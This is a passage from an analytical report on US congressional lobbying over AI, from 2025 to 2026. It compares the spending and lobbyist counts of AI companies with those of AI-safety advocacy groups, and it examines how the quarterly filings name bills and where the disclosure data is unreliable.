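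### How the ratio changes

The ratios below use the 2025 amounts, with OpenAI at $2.7 million, the midpoint of its range. They leave out trade groups, because a company's report should already include the part of its membership dues that pays for lobbying.

The figures for two strict groups, ControlAI and the AI Policy Network, have large gaps, so the table also shows the comparison with an allowance for their spending. The allowance assumes that each spent $230,000 a quarter, the rate in Americans for Responsible Innovation's 2024 report. The AI Policy Network registered its own lobbyists in April 2025 and ControlAI's US organization did so in July, so the allowance covers five quarters in total, or $1.15 million. It replaces the $130,000 from Skyline.

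| Advocacy groups included | Advocacy total | OpenAI and Anthropic ($5.8 million) | All seven companies ($74 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | $0.13 million | 45 to 1 | 570 to 1 |
| Strict, with allowance | $1.15 million | 5 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
| Middle | $0.91 million | 6 to 1 | 81 to 1 |
| Middle, with allowance | $1.93 million | 3 to 1 | 38 to 1 |
| Broad, without Americans for Responsible Innovation | $0.96 million | 6 to 1 | 77 to 1 |
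| Broad | $2.1 million to $3.1 million | 2 or 3 to 1 | 24 to 36 to 1 |
| Broad, with allowance | $3.1 million to $4.1 million | Less than 2 to 1 | 18 to 24 to 1 |

The most striking figure in the table, 570 to 1, is the least reliable. It compares spending by seven companies with the fees one group paid to one outside firm. Adding a plausible estimate of the strict groups' spending on their own staff reduces the ratio by almost nine-tenths.

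Using all seven companies instead of the two AI developers multiplies every ratio by about 13. Once the allowance is included, the choice between the strict and middle definitions matters less than whether to count Americans for Responsible Innovation. That group accounts for more than half of the broad total even at its lowest estimate, and without it the broad total is only slightly larger than the middle one.

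Together, the seven companies spent at least 18 times as much as the advocacy groups under every assumption, so errors of a few hundred thousand dollars can't reverse that result. The comparison with only OpenAI and Anthropic is much less certain. Under the broad definition with the allowance, those two companies together spent less than twice as much as the advocacy groups, and unrecorded spending by another large advocacy group could make the totals nearly equal.

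The gap probably widened in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic spent $5.75 million from January to June, nearly as much as in all of 2025. If the middle groups kept up their 2025 pace, they spent about $460,000 in those six months, for a ratio of about 13 to 1, twice the 2025 figure. If Amazon also spent as much in the second quarter as in the first, all seven companies together spent about $42 million in the half-year, for a ratio of about 92 to 1. That is a smaller change from 2025 because the largest companies' budgets grew slowly.

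Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation and no accountability, according to Infobae. The totals support his claim of a large imbalance, but they don't show which side the money was on because the form has no place for a filer's position. "All" is also too strong, since groups seeking binding rules spent at least $2 million in 2025.

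### Totals that cover every subject

A company's reported spending covers everything it lobbies on. According to Axios, Microsoft's subjects in early 2026 included tax, digital trade and software patents as well as AI in education, while Meta's included encryption and the flow of data across borders. The $74 million is a fair measure of these companies' lobbying capacity, but it overstates their spending on AI policy and, even more, their spending on rules for the most dangerous systems.

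If only a tenth of the spending by Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft concerned AI, their $63 million would shrink to about $6 million, and the ratio of all seven companies' spending to that of the middle groups would drop from 81 to 1 to about 19 to 1. The one-tenth share is arbitrary, and the filings don't show whether the right figure is 5 percent or 40 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic make a cleaner comparison because nearly everything they lobby on has some connection with AI, though that includes copyright, data centers and government contracts.

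Some databases, such as Congress.wiki, deal with this by splitting each filing's amount evenly among its subjects, but the result can be arbitrary. The U.S. Senate record of Encode's report for the second quarter of 2025 lists $50,000 and four issue codes, so each code receives $12,500. Encode's work on the defense bill, the subject in the report closest to catastrophic risk, is therefore counted as $12,500 of spending, however much time its two lobbyists spent on it.

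Splitting the same $50,000 by bill gives different results. H.R. 1 appears under two codes, alone under one and with the TAKE IT DOWN Act under the other.

| Method of splitting Encode's $50,000 | Defense bill | H.R. 1 | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly by code, then by piece of legislation | $12,500 | $18,750 | $18,750 |
| Evenly by bill number (the TAKE IT DOWN Act has two) | $12,500 | $12,500 | $25,000 |
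| Evenly by piece of legislation | $16,667 | $16,667 | $16,667 |
| Whole amount assigned to each | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Estimates of what Encode spent on H.R. 1 can therefore range from $12,500 to $50,000, even when they use the same information about what its lobbyists did. Assigning the full $50,000 to each bill gives the most Encode could have spent on any one of them, apart from rounding, but adding those maximums together would overstate the total as $150,000.

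Dividing a filer's spending evenly among its issue codes also makes its apparent AI spending depend on how many codes it uses for that work. A filer that lists all its AI work under one code and other subjects under nine appears to spend a tenth of its budget on AI. If it repeats the same AI work under five codes, as ControlAI's outside firm did in 2024, the share rises with no extra lobbying. Any ratio between advocacy groups' and companies' spending that relies on even splits therefore partly reflects how each side fills in the form.

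### Industry-wide totals

According to Issue One's analysis, 11 large technology, social media and AI companies and their leading trade associations spent $41.8 million on lobbying from January to June 2026, about 10 percent more than the $38 million they spent a year earlier. A subheading on the analysis mistakenly gives $41.8 million as the total for April to June alone. The amounts listed for that quarter add up to about $21.5 million, and the headline figure of $230,000 a day matches that total only over six months. Tech Oversight's *$653 Million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists* (2026) reproduces Issue One's company figures for the first quarter, which account for most of the rest of the $41.8 million.

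Issue One's total is close to the $42 million for the seven companies above, but only by coincidence. Issue One lists no amount for Amazon. It includes about $4.5 million from Snap, X, ByteDance, and TikTok's American joint venture, whose interests in Washington mostly concern social media. It also uses the higher figures for Alphabet and Microsoft, and adds trade associations' spending to that of their member companies, which counts some dues twice. The double counting is small, since TechNet and NetChoice together reported only $500,000 in the second quarter.

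One late filing shows the difference in scale between the two sides. Issue One raised its total by $740,000 after the TikTok venture's second-quarter report appeared on the Senate's website. That increase was about four-fifths of the middle groups' known spending for a year.

Bloomberg Government, a news and data service, instead measures how much lobbying firms earn from AI work, which leaves out companies' own lobbyists. Its *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) gives a record $37.2 million for the last quarter of 2025 and almost $130 million for the year. *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*, also from Bloomberg Government, put the firms' earnings at almost $92 million for the first three quarters and noted that Meta, Microsoft, Google and other large companies had spent millions more in-house.

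The $130 million understates total AI lobbying because it omits in-house work, and it may overstate what lobbying firms earned from AI. A firm reports one sum per client, so Bloomberg Government must either count the whole fee when a report mentions AI or estimate a share. Adding the $130 million to the companies' own totals would count fees twice, because the companies' reports already include what they paid these firms.

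Total spending on AI lobbying doesn't measure the AI industry's side of the argument either. Oprysko found that more than 100 clients, including universities, nonprofits and advocacy groups, hired lobbyists on AI for the first time in early 2026. Many wanted to sell products to the government or avoid surprises. Coretsu, a start-up that sells AI tools to government, paid five firms $610,000 in one quarter, far more than Anthropic paid its outside firms. The drone maker Lucid Bots paid $30,000. The total also includes fees paid by the Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Network.

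The Bloomberg figures may not form a consistent series. Oprysko, using Bloomberg Government's analysis, reports more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier, which implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025. But if firms had earned $39 million then, the $37.2 million they earned at the end of that year would not have been a record. Bloomberg Government may have widened its search terms or picked up late filings between the two analyses. The apparent rise from $37.2 million to $53 million, over 40 percent in a single quarter, therefore probably overstates how fast AI lobbying is growing.

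## Counting lobbyists

In 2025, 3,570 people, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported working on AI at least once. The known filings of the AI safety advocacy groups have listed about 20 lobbyists in total since 2023. A head count avoids the accounting choices that make spending totals hard to compare, but the result depends on whether it counts people, clients or lobbyist-client pairs.

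### People, clients and pairs

Suppose a chipmaker hires four lobbyists, Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev. A bank also hires Ana and Ben, and a safety group hires Ana. That makes four people, three clients and seven lobbyist-client pairs, where a pair is one lobbyist working for one client. If the bank also hires Carla and Dev the following year, the number of pairs rises to nine, while the numbers of people and clients stay the same.

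The choice also affects how lopsided the lobbying looks. In the first year, the two companies make up 67 percent of the clients but 86 percent of the pairs. The people can't be divided between the two sides, because Ana works for both.

Counting people misses the extra work when a lobbyist takes on more clients, and counting clients gives a company with 60 lobbyists the same weight as a charity with one. Counting lobbyist-client pairs captures both added clients and added lobbyists, but it can exaggerate effort. Ana counts as three pairs, though she has only one working day to divide among her clients.

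### The growth since 2022

Public Citizen, which campaigns for AI regulation, made all three counts in February 2026, using House lobbying filings for 2020 to 2025. It searched for variants of "artificial intelligence" and for autonomous vehicles and systems, data centers, and a few other terms such as "large language model" and "facial recognition". It took the total number of federal lobbyists from OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics.

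| Year | Lobbyists reporting AI work | All federal lobbyists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11,530 | 11% |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 12,189 | 10% |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 12,663 | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 12,913 | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 13,028 | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 13,699 | 26% |

The number of lobbyists counted barely changed until 2022, then grew by almost 900 in each of the next two years and by 469 in 2025. About 90 percent of those counted in 2025 mentioned AI itself. The other 350 or so matched only on another term, and excluding them would lower the share of federal lobbyists to about 23 percent.

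The number of lobbyist-client pairs rose 265 percent, from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025, while the number of individual lobbyists rose 168 percent. The average AI lobbyist had about 1.3 AI clients in 2022 and 1.7 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of clients rose from just over 300 to more than 1,000. Each client had between five and six lobbyists on average in 2022 and about six in 2025, so most of the growth came from new clients rather than existing clients building much bigger teams.

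Public Citizen sometimes describes the 6,110 pairs as lobbyists whom clients "hired". Readers could easily take this to mean 6,110 different people, which would be nearly half of all federal lobbyists.

Its figures for data centers also conflict. It reports a 449 percent rise in lobbyists who mentioned them, from 68 in 2022 to more than 400 in 2025, but a 449 percent rise would give about 373. Elsewhere it puts the growth at nearly 500 percent, which fits the figure of more than 400.

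### Corporate and other clients

Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairs in 2025, or 82 percent. The other 1,094 pairs, 18 percent, belonged to unions, universities, advocacy organizations and other non-corporate clients. Public Citizen concludes that nearly all the voices Congress hears on AI represent corporate interests, which slightly overstates an 82 percent share. The 18 percent can't be used to measure safety advocacy, because it groups universities that want research money with organizations that warn of extinction.

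The largest teams in 2025 all worked for companies or business groups:

| Client | Lobbyists reporting AI work |
|---|---|
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | 91 |
| Microsoft | 63 |
| Meta | 55 |
| Intuit | 51 |
| Adobe and Amazon | 48 each |
| Google and the Information Technology Industry Council | 45 each |
| Scale AI | 44 |
| Advanced Micro Devices | 43 |

Nvidia had 28 AI lobbyists, the same number as Walmart and the American Hospital Association. Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software, had more than Google. Public Citizen names 31 clients, each with at least 28 lobbyists. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't among them, so neither can have had more than 28. Companies that directly control the most advanced models therefore supplied only a small part of the corporate total.

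The breakdown by industry supports the same conclusion. Software and services companies had 1,448 pairs, which Public Citizen gives as 30 percent of all AI lobbyists. That figure is only correct as a share of corporate clients' pairs, and the share of all 6,110 pairs is 24 percent. Media and entertainment, the category that includes Meta and Google, had 434 pairs, and financial services had 382. Many of these clients probably care about how they may use AI in their own business and have no position on whether an advanced system could escape human control.

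### Too many and too few

The main reason to think 3,570 is too high is that it counts everyone who lobbied on AI at all. A hospital lobbyist might spend the year on Medicare payments and have one meeting about diagnostic software. If the filing describes that software as AI, the lobbyist counts the same as someone who works only on AI. The filings don't record how much time lobbyists spend on each subject, so nobody can convert the 3,570 into full-time jobs.

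Meta's figures show roughly how the size of a company's whole lobbying team compares with that of its AI team. Issue One (2025) counted 87 Meta lobbyists on all subjects in the first nine months of 2025, and Public Citizen found 55 who reported AI work over the full year. If both groups counted Meta's subsidiaries in the same way, at most 63 percent of its lobbyists reported working on AI, and some of those 55 may have done very little AI work.

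The same search also misses people. Public Citizen gives the example of a filing that mentions only "energy infrastructure", which could well mean data centers but could mean many other things. The search also misses filers who list a bill by number and title if the title contains none of the search terms. For example, it would miss someone who wrote only "Chip Security Act", even though that bill concerns the chips that train AI models. No search of the filings can find people who advise on policy without registering.

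Inconsistent spelling of names causes smaller errors. ProPublica warns that its database may list a lobbyist twice if filers spell the name in two ways. One entry lists both "M J Kenny", with past jobs in the office of the Senate Democratic whip, and "MJ Kenny", with none. These are almost certainly the same person. Such duplicates can inflate the total and lower the apparent share of lobbyists who once worked in government.

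These errors bias the count in opposite directions, and I wouldn't assume that they cancel out. The figure of 3,570 is better evidence of how many lobbyists do some work involving AI than of how many people are trying to shape rules for it. The growth since 2022 is more reliable than the total for any one year because the search terms stayed the same. Still, some of that growth may come from filers who began adding "AI" to descriptions of work they were already doing.

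### Six companies in 2026

Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) gives a more recent count for a narrower group. Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, slightly more than one for every two members of Congress. Alphabet had 88 and Meta had 86, together more than half the total. Issue One (2026) puts the six companies' total at 324 for the second quarter.

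Issue One's figure of 307 can't be added to or directly compared with Public Citizen's figures. It covers three months instead of a year, and it includes lobbyists who worked only on taxes, privacy or children's use of social media. It also includes 30 people at lobbying firms that represent at least two of the six companies. If Issue One counted each of them once, the number of lobbyist-company pairs may be higher than 307. If it counted them once per company, the number of people is lower than 307.

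### The advocacy groups' lobbyists

No published study counts lobbyists for the advocacy groups as a class, but the groups' filings list them by name. The AI Policy Network (Senate ID 401109519) has the largest known team. Its report for the second quarter of 2026 lists seven lobbyists: Shaun Taylor, Chris Stewart, Liam Anderson, Clay White, Ethan Saxon, Carrie Adams and Anderson Ferguson. Stewart and Ferguson are former members of the House. The first-quarter report lists the same people except Ferguson.

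The filings name seven people on this team. The two quarterly reports list 13 names between them and Skyline Capitol's registration lists three, so adding up the filings would count some people more than once.

The table gives the number of different people named in each group's known filings. The filings date from 2023 to 2026, so some of these people have probably stopped lobbying.

| Group | Narrowest definition met | Named lobbyists | Date of the names |
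|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Network | Strict | 7 | Second quarter of 2026 |
| ControlAI | Strict | At least 1 | 2025 or later |
| Future of Life Institute | Middle | At least 4 | Early registration |
| Center for AI Policy | Middle | At least 2 | 2023 |
| Alliance for Secure AI Action | Broad | 3 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
| Encode | Broad | 2 | Second quarter of 2025 |
| American Security Fund | Broad | At least 1 | 2026 |
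| Open Philanthropy Action Fund | Broad, doubtful | 4 | Second quarter of 2026 |

The count is at least 8 people under the strict definition, 14 under the middle one and 20 under the broad one, or 24 if the Open Philanthropy Action Fund is included. Some entries are based on a single name, such as Tyler Deaton in a U.S. Senate record for the American Security Fund.

The table omits two important groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Both have in-house lobbyists, and the second has also used at least three outside firms. If each had a team of seven, like the AI Policy Network's, the broad total would rise from 20 to 34.

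The six companies' 324 lobbyists outnumber the 20 by about 16 to one, and the larger total of 34 by about ten to one. If only 63 percent of the companies' lobbyists worked on AI, the most that the Meta comparison allows, the ten-to-one ratio would fall to six to one. The companies have a clear advantage by every count, but it is much smaller than their advantage in spending.

One reason is that companies spend more per lobbyist. Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, or about $83,000 for each of its 86 lobbyists. *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) gives $4.13 million for Alphabet, or about $47,000 per lobbyist. Encode spent $50,000 on two lobbyists in the second quarter of 2025, or $25,000 each. Because these averages include travel, research and overhead as well as pay, they don't show that Meta's lobbyists are better, but they do suggest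 that those lobbyists have more support or spend more of their time lobbying.

Counting only in-house staff can completely hide the difference between two organizations' lobbying. Anthropic's own report for the second quarter of 2026 lists seven lobbyists, the same number as the AI Policy Network's. But Anthropic reported spending nearly $2 million that quarter, and it also pays outside firms whose lobbyists appear on separate reports, while the network's seven already include people from its outside firm.

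The number of pairs can also exceed the number of lobbyists on the advocacy side. If all three of Skyline's lobbyists worked for both the network and the Alliance for Secure AI Action, which named three lobbyists of its own, the two groups would have ten lobbyists between them but 13 pairs.

### What a lobbyist's past is worth

All seven of the AI Policy Network's lobbyists list past government posts. Five, including the two former members of Congress, come from Republican politics. The other two worked for Democrats. Saxon was deputy chief of staff to Senator Richard Blumenthal, and Adams worked for Senators John Fetterman and Chuck Schumer and for Nancy Pelosi. AI policy has disrupted the usual party divisions in Washington, according to an article reposted by Mehlman Consulting, a lobbying firm, so it makes sense to hire from both parties.

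By contrast, Anthropic's report lists no past government jobs for its seven lobbyists, and Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI Action list any for only one of the five they name. A blank entry is weak evidence that someone never worked in government, because GAO has often found that filers may not have properly disclosed such jobs.

Clients pay for these backgrounds. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) used filings from 1998 to 2008 to study former congressional staff who had become lobbyists. When the senator a lobbyist had once worked for left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell by 24 percent on average, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been more senior or had held more powerful committee posts.

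The timing of the drop in revenue is persuasive because a former aide knows just as much about tax law or defense procurement the day after a senator retires. If clients were paying only for knowledge, revenue shouldn't fall suddenly. They were more likely paying for a relationship with someone in power, which lost much of its value when the senator left.

By that reasoning, the AI Policy Network's connections aren't all equally valuable. White's listed employers, Stewart and Jason Chaffetz, have both left Congress, while Saxon and Adams worked for senators who still hold office. The study followed former staff, so it doesn't show how valuable a former member such as Stewart is. It also measured what clients pay, which may not reflect whether the lobbying changes anything.

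Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi compared connections with expertise more directly in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), using lobbying filings from 1999 to 2008. They treated a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to the politician's campaigns. They then looked at whether the lobbyist changed subjects when the politician moved to a different committee. A lobbyist who sells expertise in health care should stay with health care, but one who sells access to a politician should follow that politician to the new subject.

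Bertrand and colleagues found that lobbyists tended to follow the politicians they were connected to when those politicians changed committees. They also found a group of specialists with links to politicians of both parties, which suggests that expertise also helps lobbyists gain some access. Connections brought higher pay more consistently than expertise did. The study identified connections through campaign donations, which are a looser sign of a relationship than a former job, since a lobbyist may donate to a politician hoping to get to know them.

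Both studies cover a period long before Congress took much interest in advanced AI. Expertise might matter more on a new and technical subject, where few congressional offices have specialists. That would help small groups with knowledgeable staff. The filings can't show whether this is true, because the forms have a field for past government jobs but none for technical training.

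## The bills and subjects that filings name

In recent filings, three AI safety advocacy groups named 29 current measures (a measure named by two groups counts twice). One of the 29 deals mainly with catastrophic risk from AI, and 13 deal with computer chips or other controlled exports. The groups listed these measures on line 16 of the quarterly report, where filers describe in their own words what they lobbied on. Line 16 is the only part of the form where a group can show that it raised extinction with Congress, and only the AI Policy Network comes close to doing so.

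### How filers describe their subjects

The AI Policy Network includes its sentence about "uncontrolled superintelligence" even when it lists bills with little obvious connection to the subject. One is the BIS IT Modernization Act, which concerns computer systems at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The network's lobbyists may have discussed superintelligence in meetings about that bill, but the sentence is weak evidence that they did, because it appears at the top of every list.

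The network's budget entry is more specific, although it omits the sentence about superintelligence. It lists "Funding of AI alignment & AI control research" and money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that works on testing AI models. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and control researchers try to limit the damage if the systems don't. A lobbyist has little reason to raise either kind of research with Congress unless the client worries about losing control of AI.

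Fundraising appeals can be blunter than filings. In *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*, an appeal that raised $100,000, Jeffrey Starr says much of the network's focus is on the risk of humanity losing control of advanced AI. Starr also signed the network's two 2026 reports.

Other groups' filings reveal much less about their main concern. The Alliance for Secure AI Action described its subject as AI, "including implications and advancements of regulatory policies", and listed bills. The Center for AI Policy registered to work on catastrophic risks, but ProPublica's entry for it lists only one bill, the AI Labeling Act of 2023.

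ControlAI has the widest gap between its public message and the bills in its filings. It now says it doesn't support policies that fail to deal with extinction, but the bills in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Control AI* are the deepfake and digital-likeness bills from its early work with an outside firm. The group may have changed its strategy since then. It may also have wanted a law that nobody had introduced, which would have had no bill number to list.

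In its report for the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic listed "Artificial Intelligence Safety and Governance" among many subjects, including copyright, education and research funding. The public copy doesn't show the filer's name, but the registration number and San Francisco address match those on Anthropic's report for the second quarter of 2026, and four of the five lobbyists appear on both.

Two quarters later, Anthropic dropped that phrase and wrote of AI "Oversight" instead. It also expanded its list from two numbered bills to twelve. Someone who tracked the phrase would conclude that Anthropic had stopped lobbying on AI safety, when the company may only have rewritten its list.

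### Which filers name which bills

Of the bills named in these filings, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act most directly addresses catastrophic risk. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on 29 September 2025, according to the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). LegisLetter's *S. 2938* explains that the Department of Energy would have 90 days after enactment to set up a program to test the most powerful AI systems for dangerous behavior. Developers that didn't comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

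Two of the other bills concern chips. The GAIN AI Act would put American buyers of advanced chips ahead of buyers in countries such as China, and the Chip Security Act would require ways to check where exported chips end up. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act is about protecting advanced AI from foreign theft.

The table compares four AI filers with two organizations that have other priorities. FDD Action (2026) is a national-security advocacy group, and the American Association for Justice (2026) represents trial lawyers. The American Security Fund's entries come from its outside firm, Allegiance Strategies (2025). A dash means no mention was found.

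| Measure | AI Policy Network, Q2 2026 | Alliance for Secure AI Action, Q4 2025 | American Security Fund, Q3 2025 | Anthropic, Q4 2025 and Q2 2026 | FDD Action, Q4 2025 | American Association for Justice, Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| GAIN AI Act | – | Yes | – | Q4 2025 only | Yes | – |
| Chip Security Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Q2 2026 only | Yes | – |
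| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Annual defense bill | 2027 bill | 2026 bill | Amendment to an expired bill | 2027 bill, Q2 2026 only | 2026 bill | 2026 bill, on liability |
| Preemption of state AI laws | – | – | – | – | – | Yes, as "the AI moratorium" |

Only the AI Policy Network names the Risk Evaluation Act, while five of the six filers name the Chip Security Act and all six name a version of the defense bill. The bills that most filers name are the least useful for identifying what worries them.

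The row for preemption probably understates how many of these filers lobbied on it. Legis1 reports that Congress rejected federal preemption twice in 2025. Supporters of preemption had tried to put it in H.R. 1 and later in the defense bill, so a filer that named only the defense bill could have spent the whole quarter lobbying on preemption. Encode did use the word "preemption" in its 2025 report, and the trial lawyers wrote "the AI moratorium", the common name for the H.R. 1 proposal.

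### How many of the bills concern catastrophe

The share of bills that concern catastrophic risk depends on how strictly one defines the category. Under a narrow rule, a bill counts only if its main purpose is to assess or limit a danger that could kill very large numbers of people. A wider rule also includes bills on testing AI systems, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and securing advanced models, all of which could reduce catastrophic risk along with other harms.

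The next table applies both rules to the three advocacy groups in the comparison. It leaves out bills that expired with the previous Congress and four budget bills that the AI Policy Network listed only by number. It counts the House and Senate versions of a bill as one. Most of the sorting is based on the bills' titles, so another reader might classify a few differently.

| Filer | Current measures | Catastrophic risk, narrow rule | Catastrophic risk, wider rule | Chips and exports |
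|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Network | 19 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Alliance for Secure AI Action | 7 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| American Security Fund | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 29 | 1 (3%) | 7 (24%) | 13 (45%) |

The Alliance's four chip bills include the RESTRICT Act, which it listed between two other chip bills. Counting the network's entry on alignment and control research as a thirtieth measure would raise the narrow total to two out of 30.

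A low share doesn't mean these groups avoid talking about extinction. They can lobby only on bills that members introduce, and few of those concern catastrophe. Limits on chips also affect who can build the most powerful systems, so a group that fears those systems has a reason to support the limits. And a count gives every bill equal weight, even if the network's lobbyists spent half their time on the Risk Evaluation Act.

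Chip bills also have better prospects than most. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill on AI chip exports, on 21 January 2026. ML Strategies (2026), a Washington consulting firm, described the approval as a rare moment of near-unanimous agreement between the parties. The AI Policy Network didn't name the bill in its report for January to March, but did in the next one. This is slight evidence that advocates' lists of bills follow the agenda in Congress as well as their own priorities.

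### The same bill for different reasons

Some organizations name the same bills as the safety groups for reasons unrelated to extinction. In its report for the last quarter of 2025, FDD Action listed four of the seven measures on the Alliance's list for the same quarter: the GAIN AI Act, the Chip Security Act, the SAFE Chips Act and the defense bill. It entered the chip bills under the code for banking, among measures on Iranian sanctions, Russian oil and Chinese access to American technology. Those surrounding entries suggest that it wants to keep chips away from foreign adversaries.

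The American Association for Justice gave clearer reasons. It lobbied on the defense bill "with specific regard to liability immunity" and on the AI moratorium as a civil justice issue. It also named the GUARD Act, the chatbot bill on the Alliance's list. Trial lawyers need laws that let people sue, so a federal ban on state AI rules could leave them with fewer cases. They could therefore take the same position as a safety group without sharing its fears.

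A researcher who counted an organization as a safety advocate whenever it named one of the Alliance's bills would also overstate spending. FDD Action and the American Association for Justice reported $300,000 and $1.48 million, in one quarter each. Together they would add $1.78 million, nearly twice the known 2025 spending of all the groups mainly concerned with AI catastrophe.

The overlap is even less informative for spending bills. The AI Policy Network listed H.R. 8845, the 2027 funding bill for commerce, justice and science, with its entry on alignment research. Defenders of Wildlife (2026) lobbied on the same bill over the North Atlantic right whale and ship speed limits, and SEMI, a chip industry trade group, lobbied on it over federal semiconductor research.

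Filers don't have to state on the form whether they support a bill, so opponents can also look like allies. In late 2025, Anthropic lobbied on "all provisions" of the SPEED Act, which would shorten environmental reviews of construction projects. Defenders of Wildlife listed the same bill in 2026. An AI company presumably wants its data centers and power lines approved faster, while a wildlife group is more likely to fear weaker reviews.

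Press releases often identify bills that filings leave out. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI Applauds Committee Passage of Key Bills Targeting AI Chip Exports* (2026) welcomes a House committee's approval of the MATCH Act and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. Such statements can't always be matched to a filing, since Legis1 notes that the group named no particular bills in one recent engagement.

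### Bills that no longer exist

A bill that hasn't become law expires when a Congress ends, and the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Filers don't always remove expired bills from their lists. Allegiance Strategies named 20 measures in its report on the American Security Fund for the first quarter of 2025, and all 20 were from the 118th Congress. By the third quarter the firm had added three current measures, so 20 of the 23 entries were still out of date.

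In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Allegiance Strategies corrected some details but still listed 19 of the old bills. It also listed Senate Amendment 3139 under the 2026 defense bill instead of the 2024 one. Amendment numbers don't carry over to a new Congress, so the revised entry probably refers to the wrong amendment.

Allegiance most likely copied its text from one report to the next. Lobbyists may have good reason to keep promoting an idea after a bill expires, because members often reintroduce bills. Members did reintroduce two bills on Allegiance's list, the TEST AI Act and the CREATE AI Act, and the AI Policy Network named them by their new numbers in 2026. But a lobbyist working on the new versions would normally list those numbers too.

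More than one firm copies old entries. A report for the last quarter of 2025, signed by Gracey Roskam under a different registration, lists the same 20 expired entries in nearly the same words. In 2026, the American Association for Justice, which has a far larger lobbying budget, listed H.R. 6149 as the Protecting Kids on Social Media Act, which is almost certainly the previous Congress's bill.

The American Security Fund's old list includes the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act, which would count as a catastrophic-risk bill even under the narrow rule. Including expired bills would raise the narrow count from one to two, but it would also raise the number of measures from 29 to 49, so the share would barely change, at 4 percent. It would distort claims about timing more. Someone who counted mentions of the old Kids Online Safety Act in these four reports would find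 lobbying on it as late as March 2026, more than a year after it expired.

### Linking text to bills

Researchers who study lobbying on particular bills need software to read line 16 because tens of thousands of reports are filed each year. The best-known example is LobbyView, a database created by the political scientist In Song Kim at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It finds bill numbers and titles in the text and links them to information about the bills, such as their sponsors. Researchers can then see which companies lobbied on the same legislation.

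Bill numbers are the easiest thing to search for, but numbering restarts with each Congress, so the same number can refer to different bills. H.R. 7567 is a 2024 bill on digital exploitation in Allegiance's list and the farm bill in the 2026 reports of Defenders of Wildlife and the American Association for Justice. S. 3050 was the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act of 2023, but FDD Action lists that number for a bill on foreign financing.

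Software that relied only on a report's date would therefore make different errors with the same text. For a report dated April 2025, it would find no match for H.R. 7567, because the new Congress hadn't yet reached that number. For one dated a year later, it would wrongly record the American Security Fund as lobbying on the farm bill. Checking the bill's title would catch this mistake, unless the filer had left the title out, as Allegiance did in 2026 for S. 3897.

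Filings can also list one proposal under several numbers or none. The Alliance listed the 2026 defense bill as H.R. 3838 and S. 2296, while FDD Action listed S. 1071, so a search for shared numbers would miss that they had lobbied on the same annual bill. Anthropic gave no number for the 2027 defense bill, which the AI Policy Network listed as H.R. 8800 and S. 4784, so only a match on the title would connect their filings.

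Different bills can also have similar names. The AI Policy Network listed both the AI Guardrails Act of 2026 (S. 4113) and the GUARDRAILS Act (S. 4216). The Alliance and the trial lawyers both listed the GUARD Act, and the trial lawyers also listed the Guard VA Benefits Act, which is about veterans. Software that matches titles loosely enough to allow for spelling mistakes could treat some of these as the same bill. A single wrong digit in a bill number can also identify the wrong bill, since the AI LEAD Act on the trial lawyers' list is S. 2937 and the Risk Evaluation Act is S. 2938.

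A person can catch most of these errors in the advocacy groups' filings by reading each report, because a dozen organizations produce at most a few dozen reports a year. More than 1,000 clients lobbied on AI in 2025, too many for anyone to check this way. A study that checked the advocacy groups' reports by hand and the companies' reports only by machine would have different errors in each set, so a careful study would also check a random sample of the company reports by hand.

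## Contact with Congress that leaves no filing

Lobbying reports on AI leave out much of what members of Congress hear about the subject. The exemptions in the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) cover much of a small advocacy group's ordinary work.

Testimony to a committee is not a lobbying contact, whether spoken or submitted for the record. Written answers to an official's request for specific information are also exempt, as is anything made available to the public, such as a report, a speech or an advertisement. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes how a departing Anthropic researcher's public warning prompted several proposals from both parties in one week of September 2026. Publishing that warning required no registration. Senator Bernie Sanders then invited colleagues to a private briefing on AI risk, and the law also exempts officials acting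 in their official capacity.

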